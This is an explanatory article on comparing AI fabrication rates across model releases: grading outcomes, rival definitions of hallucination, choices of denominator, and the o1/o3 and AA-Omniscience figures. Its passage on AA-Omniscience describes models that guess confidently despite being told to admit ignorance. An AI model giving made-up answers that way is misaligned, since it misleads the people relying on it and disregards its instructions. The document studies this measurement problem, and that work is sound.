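# Comparing fabrication rates across AI model releases: denominators, claim counting and changes of definition

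## What a fabrication rate measures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact. Most researchers call this hallucination, and fabrication is a plainer name for it. A fabrication rate measures how often it happens. Developers and independent testers publish these rates as new models come out, and readers use them to judge whether a release is more reliable than the one before.

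A fabrication rate is one count divided by another. The numerator is the number of responses, or of single statements within them, that a grader has labelled as fabrications. The grader may be a person but is usually another language model. The denominator is the number of questions, answers or statements that the tester chose to divide by. A rate of 30 percent means little to a reader who doesn't know both counts, and researchers disagree about what belongs in each.

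### The four outcomes of a factual question

The simplest test is a short question with one right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, sorts responses into four outcomes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "25" is partly correct because it is accurate but lacks the requested decimal place. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a source, the response counts as an abstention.

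Abstentions need their own category because, unlike wrong answers, they don't mislead the person who asked. A test that counts only correct answers hides this difference and favours guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. The research paper it summarises, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares the model to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank earns nothing.

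Some answers are harder to classify than those in the coal example. Suppose a question asks for a month and a year, and the model gives the right year but no month. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, this answer appears to be partly correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of short questions whose answers are graded only as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its rule counts an incomplete answer that contradicts nothing as "not attempted", the same grade as an abstention. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information inside a model, uses SimpleQA with a reworded grading instruction that counts an incomplete answer as incorrect. The same response can therefore count as partly correct, an abstention or a fabrication, depending on a sentence in the grading instructions.

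Benchmarks also differ in how they count hedged answers. If a model names the wrong footballer but adds that it isn't totally sure, Wei and colleagues count the answer as incorrect. Annotators for *HalluScore* (2026), another question-answering benchmark, label a cautious answer as containing no hallucination. Even an abstention can contain a fabrication. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Its researchers read 64 abstentions by hand and found 11 in which the model declined the question and then gave false information about something related.

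### Answers from memory and answers from a document

In AA-Omniscience the model has no documents and no search tool, so it can answer only from what it retained in training. Many other tests give the model a document and ask for a summary or an answer based only on that document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, includes both kinds, along with a test that allows web search and one that uses images. Its memory test consists of short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. For its document test, people wrote requests about reports, articles and legal texts, each with an instruction to use only the text provided.

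These tests measure different abilities. A model may summarise a contract faithfully but be unreliable when recalling dates and names, or the reverse, so a fabrication rate from one kind of test can't be used to predict the rate on the other.

Tests also tend to differ in what counts as a failure. In the document test of Cheng and colleagues, a single unsupported claim fails a whole response, however long it is. A response also fails if it evades the request. In one of their examples, a model is asked why a company's revenue fell and replies only that the company "faced challenges". The reply is faithful to the document but useless to the reader. Failing it makes sense, since otherwise a model could score well by writing almost nothing. But the share of failed responses is then not a fabrication rate, because some of the failures contain no fabrication.

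### False statements and unsupported statements

When statements are checked against a document, a statement can be true even though the document doesn't support it. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *FaithBench*, a collection of summaries that human annotators checked for hallucinations. If a passage claims that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is correct but contradicts the passage. Something similar happens when the document is out of date. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question about who holds an office today, paired with a passage that names the previous holder. Copying that name is faithful to the passage, even though a newer name, which the passage doesn't support, may well be correct.

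Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, set the two standards out formally. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims lacks support in the reference text. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable claim that is untrue. The two standards agree on most answers. Take the question "Who painted *Guernica*?", with the reference answer "Pablo Picasso":

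| Response | Hallucination under reference faithfulness? | Hallucination under factual correctness? |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Picasso | No | No |
| Salvador Dalí | Yes | Yes |
| Pablo Picasso, in 1951 | Yes | Yes |
| Pablo Picasso, in 1937 | Yes | No |

In the last row, the model correctly says that Picasso painted the work in 1937, but the reference answer gives no date. A grader who applies reference faithfulness to a question like this penalises the model for adding a true detail, so a new release that tends to add true details will look worse than a terser predecessor. Valjakka and colleagues found that automated graders often apply this standard when the test is meant to measure truth.

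Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants to know what is in the contract, and a true fact from elsewhere may mislead them about it. But readers sometimes welcome an addition, so Bao and colleagues label a hallucination "benign" if the passage doesn't support it but common knowledge or logic does. They label a statement "questionable" when people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" when it is a clear hallucination that isn't benign. The fabrication rate for the same set of summaries therefore depends on which labels one counts.

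### Rival definitions of hallucination

Researchers and practitioners disagree about what "hallucination" means. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, describe two surveys of how people use the word. One covered fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage. The other reviewed 103 research papers, questioned 171 practitioners and found that the meaning drifts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) follows a common scheme that distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material or instructions the user gave.

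*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, rejects the factuality branch and treats being wrong about the world as a separate failing. It defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, either the user's input (an intrinsic hallucination) or the training data (an extrinsic one). The paper illustrates this with questions about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data end before the summer of 2024 and it names Tokyo, its answer is out of date but is not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data.

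There are practical reasons to separate hallucination from factuality. Facts change and people dispute them, so a test of factuality needs an outside authority, and the choice of authority can be controversial. Hallucination can be judged against a model's training data, which are fixed. The remedies also differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while letting it look things up improves its factual accuracy.

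Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by taking their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models were trained on. Since the models should then be able to answer, they count unverifiable answers as hallucinations along with plainly incorrect ones. Comparing releases is also difficult because the definition judges each model against its own training data. A newer release with 2024 data that still answers "Tokyo" is hallucinating under this definition, although its predecessor was not when it gave the same answer.

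Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is closer to everyday usage. They note that their mathematical results also hold under the training-data definition, because the results assume error-free training data, which cannot support a false statement. Real training data contain errors, so a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data has hallucinated under Kalai and colleagues' definition but not under Bang and colleagues'.

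Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to keep all of these usages but have researchers state the terms of the one they use. They begin with a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. Researchers who work on summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while those who work on general questions might not, because it is true.

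To settle such cases, Liu and colleagues ask the designer of a test to specify three things in advance. The *reference world* is whatever counts as true for the test, such as a document, a database, a chessboard or the real world. The *view* is the part of it that the model can see. The *conflict policy* is the rule for which source to follow when two disagree. A grader can then mark each claim in a response as true, false or unknown. The response is a hallucination if at least one claim is false, and unknown claims don't count. If a model gives a population for Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, and no source gives one, the claim is unknown, whereas a grader using reference faithfulness would count it as a hallucination.

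Liu and colleagues concede that general questions have no complete reference world, and recommend using a limited, versioned source, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia from a given date. They also want to reserve the word for mistaken beliefs, excluding cases where a model has in some sense registered its uncertainty but answers confidently anyway. Their formal rule can't distinguish the two because it uses only the response. Still, their proposal is probably the more useful of the two for comparing releases, because it lets a reader check whether two rates use the word in the same way. It doesn't settle which usage is right.

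Some usages are further from the ordinary meaning than any of these. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines a hallucination as an answer given when the model should have abstained. One of its tests uses questions with the supporting evidence removed, so any answer counts against the model, even a true one.

### The case definition

Epidemiologists call the written rule for what to count a case definition. They have to decide "what to call a case" before counting anything, according to BYU-Idaho's *Chapter 2*, a university textbook chapter on disease surveillance. A definition may have grades, as in *Lesson 1* of a training course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where a patient can be a suspected, probable or confirmed case depending on the evidence. Lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh recommend a loose definition for finding as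 many cases as possible and a tight one for analytic studies, and add that investigators often start with a loose definition and narrow it later.

Changing the definition of a case can raise the reported rate of a disease even when the disease is no more common. In an invented example, a town of 10,000 people defines a case of marsh fever as a person with a fever, a rash and a positive blood test. Doctors report 40 cases in a year, or 4 per thousand people. In January the health office drops the blood test from the definition, and doctors report 90 cases that year, or 9 per thousand. When a clerk applies the old definition to the second year's files, he finds 40 cases again. The other 50 people had a fever and a rash but no positive blood test.

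If a tester used to count only statements that contradict the source and now counts every statement the source doesn't support, the fabrication rate will probably go up, even if the model hasn't changed.

The denominator, like the definition, is one of three things that can change a fabrication rate in this way. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, its wrong answers are 30 percent of all questions, 43 percent of those it attempted and 50 percent of those it did not answer correctly. Some tests, including *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which covers memory in healthcare assistants, report the last of these measures as the "hallucination rate".

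A fabrication rate also depends on the set of questions, which testers seldom choose to be typical. Wei and colleagues kept a question for SimpleQA only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got it wrong. For their memory test, Cheng and colleagues were stricter, keeping only questions that none of five freely downloadable models had answered correctly. Such questions help distinguish strong models, but they produce many more wrong answers than ordinary ones would, so the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often a model misleads people in daily use. Any change in how testers pick the questions will also shift the rate. Bang and colleagues generate new questions for every run so that the answers can't leak into training data. To keep the difficulty steady, they sort Wikipedia pages into ten bands, from obscure to prominent, and draw 500 from each.

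## Choosing the denominator: all questions, attempted answers or non-correct responses

A tester who grades responses to a set of short factual questions gets four counts: correct answers (*C*), partly correct answers (*P*), wrong answers (*W*) and abstentions (*A*). These add up to the number of questions, *N*. Some benchmarks have no partly correct grade, so *P* is zero. Testers use *W* as the numerator of the fabrication rate but disagree about the denominator.

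| Rate | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all questions | *W* / *N* | The chance that a question gets a false answer |
| Error rate over attempts | *W* / (*C* + *P* + *W*) | The chance that an answer is false, given that the model answered |
| Error share of non-correct responses | *W* / (*P* + *W* + *A*) | The chance that a model answers falsely, given that it didn't answer correctly |

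The error rate over all questions is useful for estimating how many false answers a model will give. If a help desk passes 1,000 customer questions a day to a model with a 5 percent error rate, about 50 of the answers will be false, provided the questions are about as hard as those on the test. Abstentions don't mislead anyone, so they aren't counted as errors and keep this rate down.

The error rate over attempts suits someone who already has an answer from the model, because the questions the model declined don't affect whether that answer is right. Google's FACTS memory test includes the complement of this rate, accuracy over attempts. The Decoder reports an accuracy of 64.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 58.2 percent for its older model o3, so their error rates are about 36 and 42 percent.

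The error share of non-correct responses excludes correct answers. It is useful to a developer who wants a model to hand off any question it can't answer, perhaps to a search tool or a member of staff, and needs to know how often it will make something up instead.

The numerator is the same each time, so the error rate over all questions, which has the largest denominator, is never higher than the other two. On a test with no partly correct answers, any two of the rates also determine the remaining one:

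1 / (rate over all questions) = 1 / (rate over attempts) + 1 / (share of non-correct responses) − 1

This follows from writing *N*/*W* as 1 + *C*/*W* + *A*/*W*. The rate over attempts depends only on *C*/*W*, the ratio of correct to wrong answers, and the wrong share of non-correct responses depends only on *A*/*W*, the ratio of abstentions to wrong answers.

### "Twice as often": o1 and o3

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. The system card for the release, a document in which a developer reports its safety tests, compares them with an earlier reasoning model, o1. OpenAI (2025) ran all three on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people. These are the PersonQA results, with a last row for whatever the two published figures leave over:

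| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Remainder | 37% | 8% | 16% |

News outlets covered the rise from 16 to 33 percent. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. The New York Times put o3's rate at more than twice o1's, in a passage that IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) reproduces and PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* also quotes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in his blog post *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, found the change interesting but doubted that it deserved "dozens of headlines".

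The PersonQA accuracy and hallucination rates are probably both shares of all questions, with the remainder mostly questions the models declined. OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring "the model's accuracy on attempted answers", but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100 percent, unless the grader has a category besides right and wrong. For o1 they add up to 63 percent. The calculations below therefore assume that the denominator is all questions.

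The card could have specified its denominators in one more sentence. Without that, the numbers also allow a reading in which accuracy is a share of all questions but the hallucination rate is a share of attempts. On that reading, o1 attempted about 56 percent of the questions and o3 about 88 percent, and o3 gave a little over three times as many wrong answers as o1.

On the likelier reading, o1 gave 47 correct and 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. That makes 63 attempts, so its error rate over attempts is 16/63, or 25 percent. It failed to give a correct answer to 53 questions, so its error share of non-correct responses is 16/53, or 30 percent. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table:

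| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini | o3 ÷ o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, over all questions | 16% | 33% | 48% | 2.1 |
| PersonQA, over attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% | 1.4 |
| PersonQA, share of non-correct responses | 30% | 80% | 75% | 2.7 |
| SimpleQA, over all questions | 44% | 51% | 79% | 1.2 |
| SimpleQA, over attempts | 48% | 51% | 80% | 1.1 |
| SimpleQA, share of non-correct responses | 83% | 100% | 99% | 1.2 |

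On PersonQA, o3 did worse than o1 with all three denominators, so the headlines had the direction right. "Twice as often" is a fair description of the false answers per question asked. When a model did attempt an answer, the chance that it was wrong was 36 percent for o3 and 25 percent for o1, which is less than double. For a developer who wanted the model to admit ignorance, the difference was larger than the headlines suggested, since o3 gave a false answer to 80 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and o1 to 30 percent.

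OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes both more accurate claims and more hallucinated ones. The figures partly support this. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 92 and o1 attempted 63, and o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. With o1's error rate over attempts, o3 would have got about 23 of its 92 answers wrong. The greater number of attempts therefore accounts for roughly 7 of the 17 additional wrong answers, and the other 10 come from o3's higher error rate among the answers it gave.

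o3 got more questions right than o1, so its higher error rate doesn't mean that it knew less. The extra questions it attempted were presumably harder than average, since o1 had declined them. OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand the cause of the higher rate.

On SimpleQA the difference nearly disappears, with 51 percent of o3's answers wrong and 48 percent of o1's. OpenAI calls the effect minor there. The table as Willison quoted it on April 21, five days after the release, has only the PersonQA results, so the earliest reports had nothing to compare them with.

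On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 100 percent, so it declined almost no questions, and errors make up 100 percent of its non-correct responses. On a test without partly correct answers, any model that attempts every question has the same error share, whether it answers almost all of them correctly or almost none.

Readers can't convert a hallucination rate to a different denominator if it was published without the accuracy. Techzine also reports PersonQA hallucination rates of 30 percent for GPT-4o and 19 percent for GPT-4.5, two of OpenAI's non-reasoning models. The 33 percent for o3 is only slightly higher than GPT-4o's rate, but these figures alone don't show how often GPT-4o's answers were wrong, because that depends on how many questions it answered correctly.

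### When the rates move in opposite directions

The choice of denominator changes only the size of the gap between o1 and o3, but it changes which of o3 and o4-mini looks better on PersonQA. o4-mini gave wrong answers to 48 percent of all questions and o3 to 33 percent, but wrong answers made up 75 percent of o4-mini's non-correct responses and 80 percent of o3's. Rounding in the published figures is too small to explain this reversal. It occurs because o4-mini got far fewer questions right, so its wrong answers are divided by a larger total of 64 non-correct responses per 100 questions, compared with 41 for o3.

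The same thing can happen between successive releases of one model. Take two invented models, Heron and Otter, each with an old and a new release, and a test of 100 questions with no partly correct grade:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Over all questions | Over attempts | Share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Heron 2 | 70 | 15 | 15 | 15% | 18% | 50% |
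| Otter 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 33% | 75% |
| Otter 2 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20% | 50% | 25% |

Heron 2 gives fewer wrong answers than Heron 1, but its error share of non-correct responses rises from 40 to 50 percent. If a prime marks the new release's counts, this kind of reversal happens when

(*N* − *C*′) / (*N* − *C*) < *W*′ / *W* < 1

In words, the condition is that wrong answers fall, but by a smaller proportion than non-correct responses as a whole. Heron's wrong answers fell by a quarter, from 20 to 15, while its non-correct responses fell by 40 percent, from 50 to 30. If no answers are partly correct, the condition is equivalent to abstentions falling by a larger proportion than wrong answers, as Heron's did when they fell by half.

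With Otter the conflict is between all questions and attempts. Its wrong answers fell from 30 to 20, but its error rate over attempts rose from 33 to 50 percent. If *T* is the number of attempts, this happens when

*T*′ / *T* < *W*′ / *W* < 1

Here wrong answers fall by a smaller proportion than attempts. Otter's wrong answers fell by a third, while its attempts fell by more than half, from 90 to 40. Equivalently, correct answers fall by a larger proportion than wrong ones, and Otter's fell by two thirds.

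Both conditions can also occur in reverse, with wrong answers rising while one of the other rates falls. If a new release attempts many more questions, and gets the extra ones right more often than its predecessor did on the questions it attempted, it may give more false answers in total even though each answer is more likely to be correct.

If a test has no partly correct answers, the two reversals can't happen together. By the identity given earlier, when the rate over attempted answers and the rate over non-correct responses move in the same direction, the rate over all questions must move in that direction too.

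When the rates disagree, there is no general rule for which to trust, but the underlying counts often make the choice easy. Heron 2 gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than its predecessor, so probably no user would prefer the old release, whatever the fabrication rate among non-correct responses. Otter 2 is harder to judge. It gives fewer wrong answers than Otter 1, which may be what matters at a help desk where staff handle every question the model declines. But someone who relies on the answers it does give would do better with Otter 1, because half of Otter 2's answers are wrong.

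### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, the factual recall test from Artificial Analysis, has non-correct responses as the denominator of its hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues report three measures:

- Accuracy is *C*/*N*.
- The hallucination rate is *W*/(*P* + *W* + *A*).
- The Omniscience Index, a net score, is 100 × (*C* − *W*)/*N*. It runs from −100 to 100, with zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones.

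Tests of accuracy alone reward guessing, so the benchmark is meant to measure both how much a model knows and whether it recognises the limits of its knowledge. Its hallucination rate is described as the likelihood that a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. Each model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that guesses anyway is ignoring its instructions.

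Dividing errors by all questions mixes a model's knowledge with its tendency to guess. Suppose two models guess whenever they haven't learned an answer, and one has learned the answers to 40 of 100 questions while the other has learned 80. If all their guesses are wrong, their error rates over all questions are 60 and 20 percent, so the second model looks more cautious even though both always guess. Errors make up 100 percent of non-correct responses for both models.

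Among the models in the original paper, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) both had an accuracy of 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 percent respectively. Because their accuracy was equal, the difference must come from how they handled the questions they didn't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low hallucination rates suit systems with tools, even if the models contain little knowledge, because a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up.

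A model can have a low hallucination rate and still be wrong in most of the answers it gives. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had the lowest rate at the benchmark's launch, 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5, but it answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly. Haiku's wrong answers work out to about 22 percent of all questions, and GPT-5's to about 49 percent. Haiku declined to answer far more often, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5, at roughly 58 percent of attempts compared with 56 percent, leaving partly correct answers aside.

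The paper classifies Haiku as "lower knowledge and higher reliability". That is reasonable if reliability means that a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. But readers who think the phrase describes the answers Haiku does give will trust them far too much.

Journalists have sometimes misread the rate in a similar way. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which can't both be shares of the same total. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* correctly explains that the 91 percent rate then circulating for Gemini 3 Flash applied only to cases where the model didn't know the answer, not to all its answers.

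Converting the rate is simple if the accuracy is available:

error rate over all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

For Gemini 3 Pro, this gives 88 percent of 46 percent, or about 40 percent. Subtracting that from the accuracy gives a net score of about 14. The published score was 13, and rounding explains the difference.

Even the benchmark's launch announcement uses two denominators. In it, Jackson and colleagues wrote that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer. That statement compares wrong answers with correct ones across all questions, so it is about which models had a net score above zero. The hallucination rates further down the same page are shares of non-correct responses.

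### The shrinking base

The main objection to dividing by non-correct responses is that the denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly. A model that answered 99 questions correctly and one wrongly, and declined none, would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. Less extreme cases already appear on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of questions, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.1 answered about 22 percent of all questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 32 percent of responses that were not correct gives a hallucination rate of about 69 percent.

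The effect is clearer when Fable 5.1 is compared with its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues gave Fable 5 an accuracy of 65 percent and a net score of 43. In a later edition of the leaderboard, they gave Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67 percent and the same net score. The table below gives the three rates for both, followed by two models on the revised questions. It counts partly correct answers as abstentions, which makes the error rates over attempts slightly too high. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

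| Model and question set | Correct | Wrong | Other | Over all questions | Over attempts | Share of non-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, original | 65 | 22 | 13 | 22% | 25% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original | 67 | 24 | 9 | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised | 68 | 22 | 10 | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised | 59 | 5 | 37 | 5% | 7% | 11% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, wrong answers to the original questions rose by a percentage point or two as a share of all questions and of attempted answers, but by about ten points as a share of non-correct responses. This last share would have risen from 63 to 67 percent even if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, because Fable 5.1 got more questions right.

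Since the published scores are whole numbers, these differences are rough. They are compatible with no rise in the error rate over all questions, but not with a constant error rate among non-correct responses. The Fable 5 row also includes responses from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which the test fell back to on 9 percent of the questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the revised questions, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Its accuracy is (*s* + *h*)/(1 + *h*), where *s* is the net score and *h* the hallucination rate, both as fractions. This gives 0.65/1.11, or about 59 percent. Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 on this test, but it also makes far fewer errors. Fable's error rate is about six times Carbon's as a share of non-correct responses, a little under five times as a share of all questions,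 and between three and four times as a share of attempted answers.

A defender of the metric can reply that the shrinking base is deliberate, because the rate is meant to describe what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model that knows nearly everything but makes up answers to the rest does have a fault, and Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy and the net score alongside the rate. This defence works well for describing a single model but less well for comparing two releases, because each release's rate is based on a different set of questions, the ones it did not answer correctly. If the newer model knows more, those questions are probably harder on average. A tester with the individual responses could avoid this problem by comparing the two releases only on questions that neither answered correctly.

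The rate also slightly understates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, because lucky guesses count as correct and drop out of the denominator. Suppose a model doesn't know 50 of the answers, declines 20 of those questions and guesses at 30, and 6 of the guesses are right. It guessed 60 percent of the time, but its hallucination rate is 24/44, or 55 percent. The effect is probably small on AA-Omniscience, where most answers are exact names, dates or numbers and lucky guesses are rare.

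At the other extreme, a model can get a very low rate by answering very few questions. The lowest rate on the original questions was 1 percent, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It may have known almost none of the answers, and it presumably declined nearly every question it didn't know.

The hallucination rate is easiest to interpret when it falls while accuracy holds steady or rises. Leaving partly correct answers aside, wrong answers must then also have fallen as a share of all questions and of attempts, so all three rates improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy was unchanged from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, at what works out to about 46 percent. The share of questions attempted fell from 82 to 70 percent, and the hallucination rate fell from 61 to 36 percent. The error rate fell from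 about 33 to 20 percent of all questions and from about 40 to 28 percent of attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar change at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, against 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

Comparing models with different accuracies requires converting their hallucination rates to other denominators. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 has a hallucination rate of 86 percent of non-correct responses and Opus 4.7 has 36 percent, a ratio of 2.4. GPT-5.5 also had the highest accuracy recorded up to then, 57 percent, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 percent of all questions, 1.9 times the figure for Opus 4.7. Its error rate over attempted answers was between 37 and 39 percent, depending on how many answers were partly correct, against 28 percent for Opus 4.7.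 An answer from GPT-5.5 was therefore about 1.3 to 1.4 times as likely to be wrong as one from Opus 4.7.

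## Comparing models that decline different shares of questions

An error rate over attempts is an average over the questions that a model chose to answer, and each model chooses differently. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini have nearly the same accuracy on SimpleQA, but in the figures from Kalai and colleagues one declines about half the questions and the other almost none. The last column follows from the other three:

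| SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate over attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The 54 percent rate covers the 48 of every 100 questions that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, while the 76 percent rate covers the 99 that the other model answered. If gpt-5-thinking-mini declined the harder half, its rate would be lower even if both models knew the same facts.

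Current models also differ this widely in how often they decline to answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight of them multiple-choice questions on Arctic science with an option to abstain. When a correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while ChatGPT Astra, from the same developer, abstained 63 percent of the time. In code generation, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found refusal rates from about 1 to 32 percent. Refusals lower the fabrication rate per response but not the rate per software package mentioned.

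Differences in which questions models decline can even reverse their ranking. In an invented test of 60 easy and 40 hard questions, a model called Plover answers all of them and gets 54 easy and 10 hard ones right. Another, Wren, answers only the easy ones and gets 48 right. Wren has the lower error rate over attempted questions, 20 percent against Plover's 36, even though Plover gets only 10 percent of the easy questions wrong and Wren gets 20 percent of them wrong.

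A tester can correct for differences in how often models decline by comparing them only on questions that both attempted, forcing them to answer every question, comparing them when each answers the same share of questions, or penalizing wrong answers.

### Questions that both models attempted

The simplest correction is to drop every question that either model declined. In the invented example, this leaves the 60 easy questions, on which Plover has the lower fabrication rate. To make this correction, the tester needs each model's response to each question, which a table of percentages doesn't provide.

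The result holds only for the questions that the more cautious model answered, which are probably easier than average. Comparing more than two models is also awkward, because each additional model can remove questions from the shared set, and the tester then has to recalculate all the earlier rates.

### Forcing an answer

A tester can instead forbid abstention in the prompt, so that every model answers every question. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) calls the result a counterfactual score, the score a system would get without the option to abstain. This is a good measure of what a model knows, but not of how often it misleads people when it is free to decline, which is usually what a fabrication rate is for. Forbidding abstention may also change the answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that models sometimes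 gave different answers depending on whether the prompt forbade or allowed abstention, often enough to affect the comparisons.

Sometimes the tester can't run the model again, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn it. Choe and colleagues show that the tester can still estimate the counterfactual score from the existing responses under two conditions. The test questions must be independent of the training data, and every question must have some chance of getting an answer. A model that always declines certain questions fails the second condition, because its responses contain no evidence of how it would have done on them.

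In that case the tester can still calculate bounds. If a model gave *W* wrong answers and declined *A* of *N* questions, and no answers were partly correct, then

*W* / *N* ≤ forced error rate ≤ (*W* + *A*) / *N*

The upper bound assumes that every declined question would have produced a false answer. The range is 26 to 78 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75 to 76 percent for o4-mini, so the published counts don't settle which would make more errors if neither could abstain. On PersonQA, if questions answered neither correctly nor falsely are treated as abstentions, the range is 16 to 53 percent for o1 and 33 to 41 percent for o3. A new release is certain to have a lower error rate than its predecessor when neither can abstain only if the top of its range is below the bottom of its predecessor's.

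These ranges narrow if we assume that a model would do no better on the questions it declined than on those it answered. The lower bound then rises to the error rate over attempts, giving ranges of 54 to 78 percent for gpt-5-thinking-mini, 25 to 53 percent for o1 and 36 to 41 percent for o3. The ranges still overlap in both comparisons. The assumption is reasonable for a model that declines when it is unsure, but not for one that declines because a topic is sensitive.

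### Error against the share answered

If each answer comes with a confidence score, the tester can keep only the most confident answers and calculate the error rate among them. Repeating this for every possible share of answers kept gives a risk–coverage curve, which plots that error rate (risk) against the share of questions answered (coverage). The tester can then compare two models at the same coverage, say 80 percent.

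The curve depends on the confidence score as well as on the model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several scores for the same models. On a set of science questions, Qwen-7B's error rate at 80 percent coverage was 36.9 percent with a baseline score and 27.1 percent with a score from the model checking its own answer. On another test, the same change reduced the error rate only from 44.4 to 39.5 percent. A comparison between releases should therefore use the same kind of score for both.

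Published results usually give only one point on each curve, but that can be enough for a rough judgement. If o4-mini kept only its 48 most confident answers per 100 questions, it would match gpt-5-thinking-mini's coverage. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate too, those 48 would have to include 22 of o4-mini's 24 correct answers. That would take a nearly perfect confidence score, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is very probably the better model at equal coverage.

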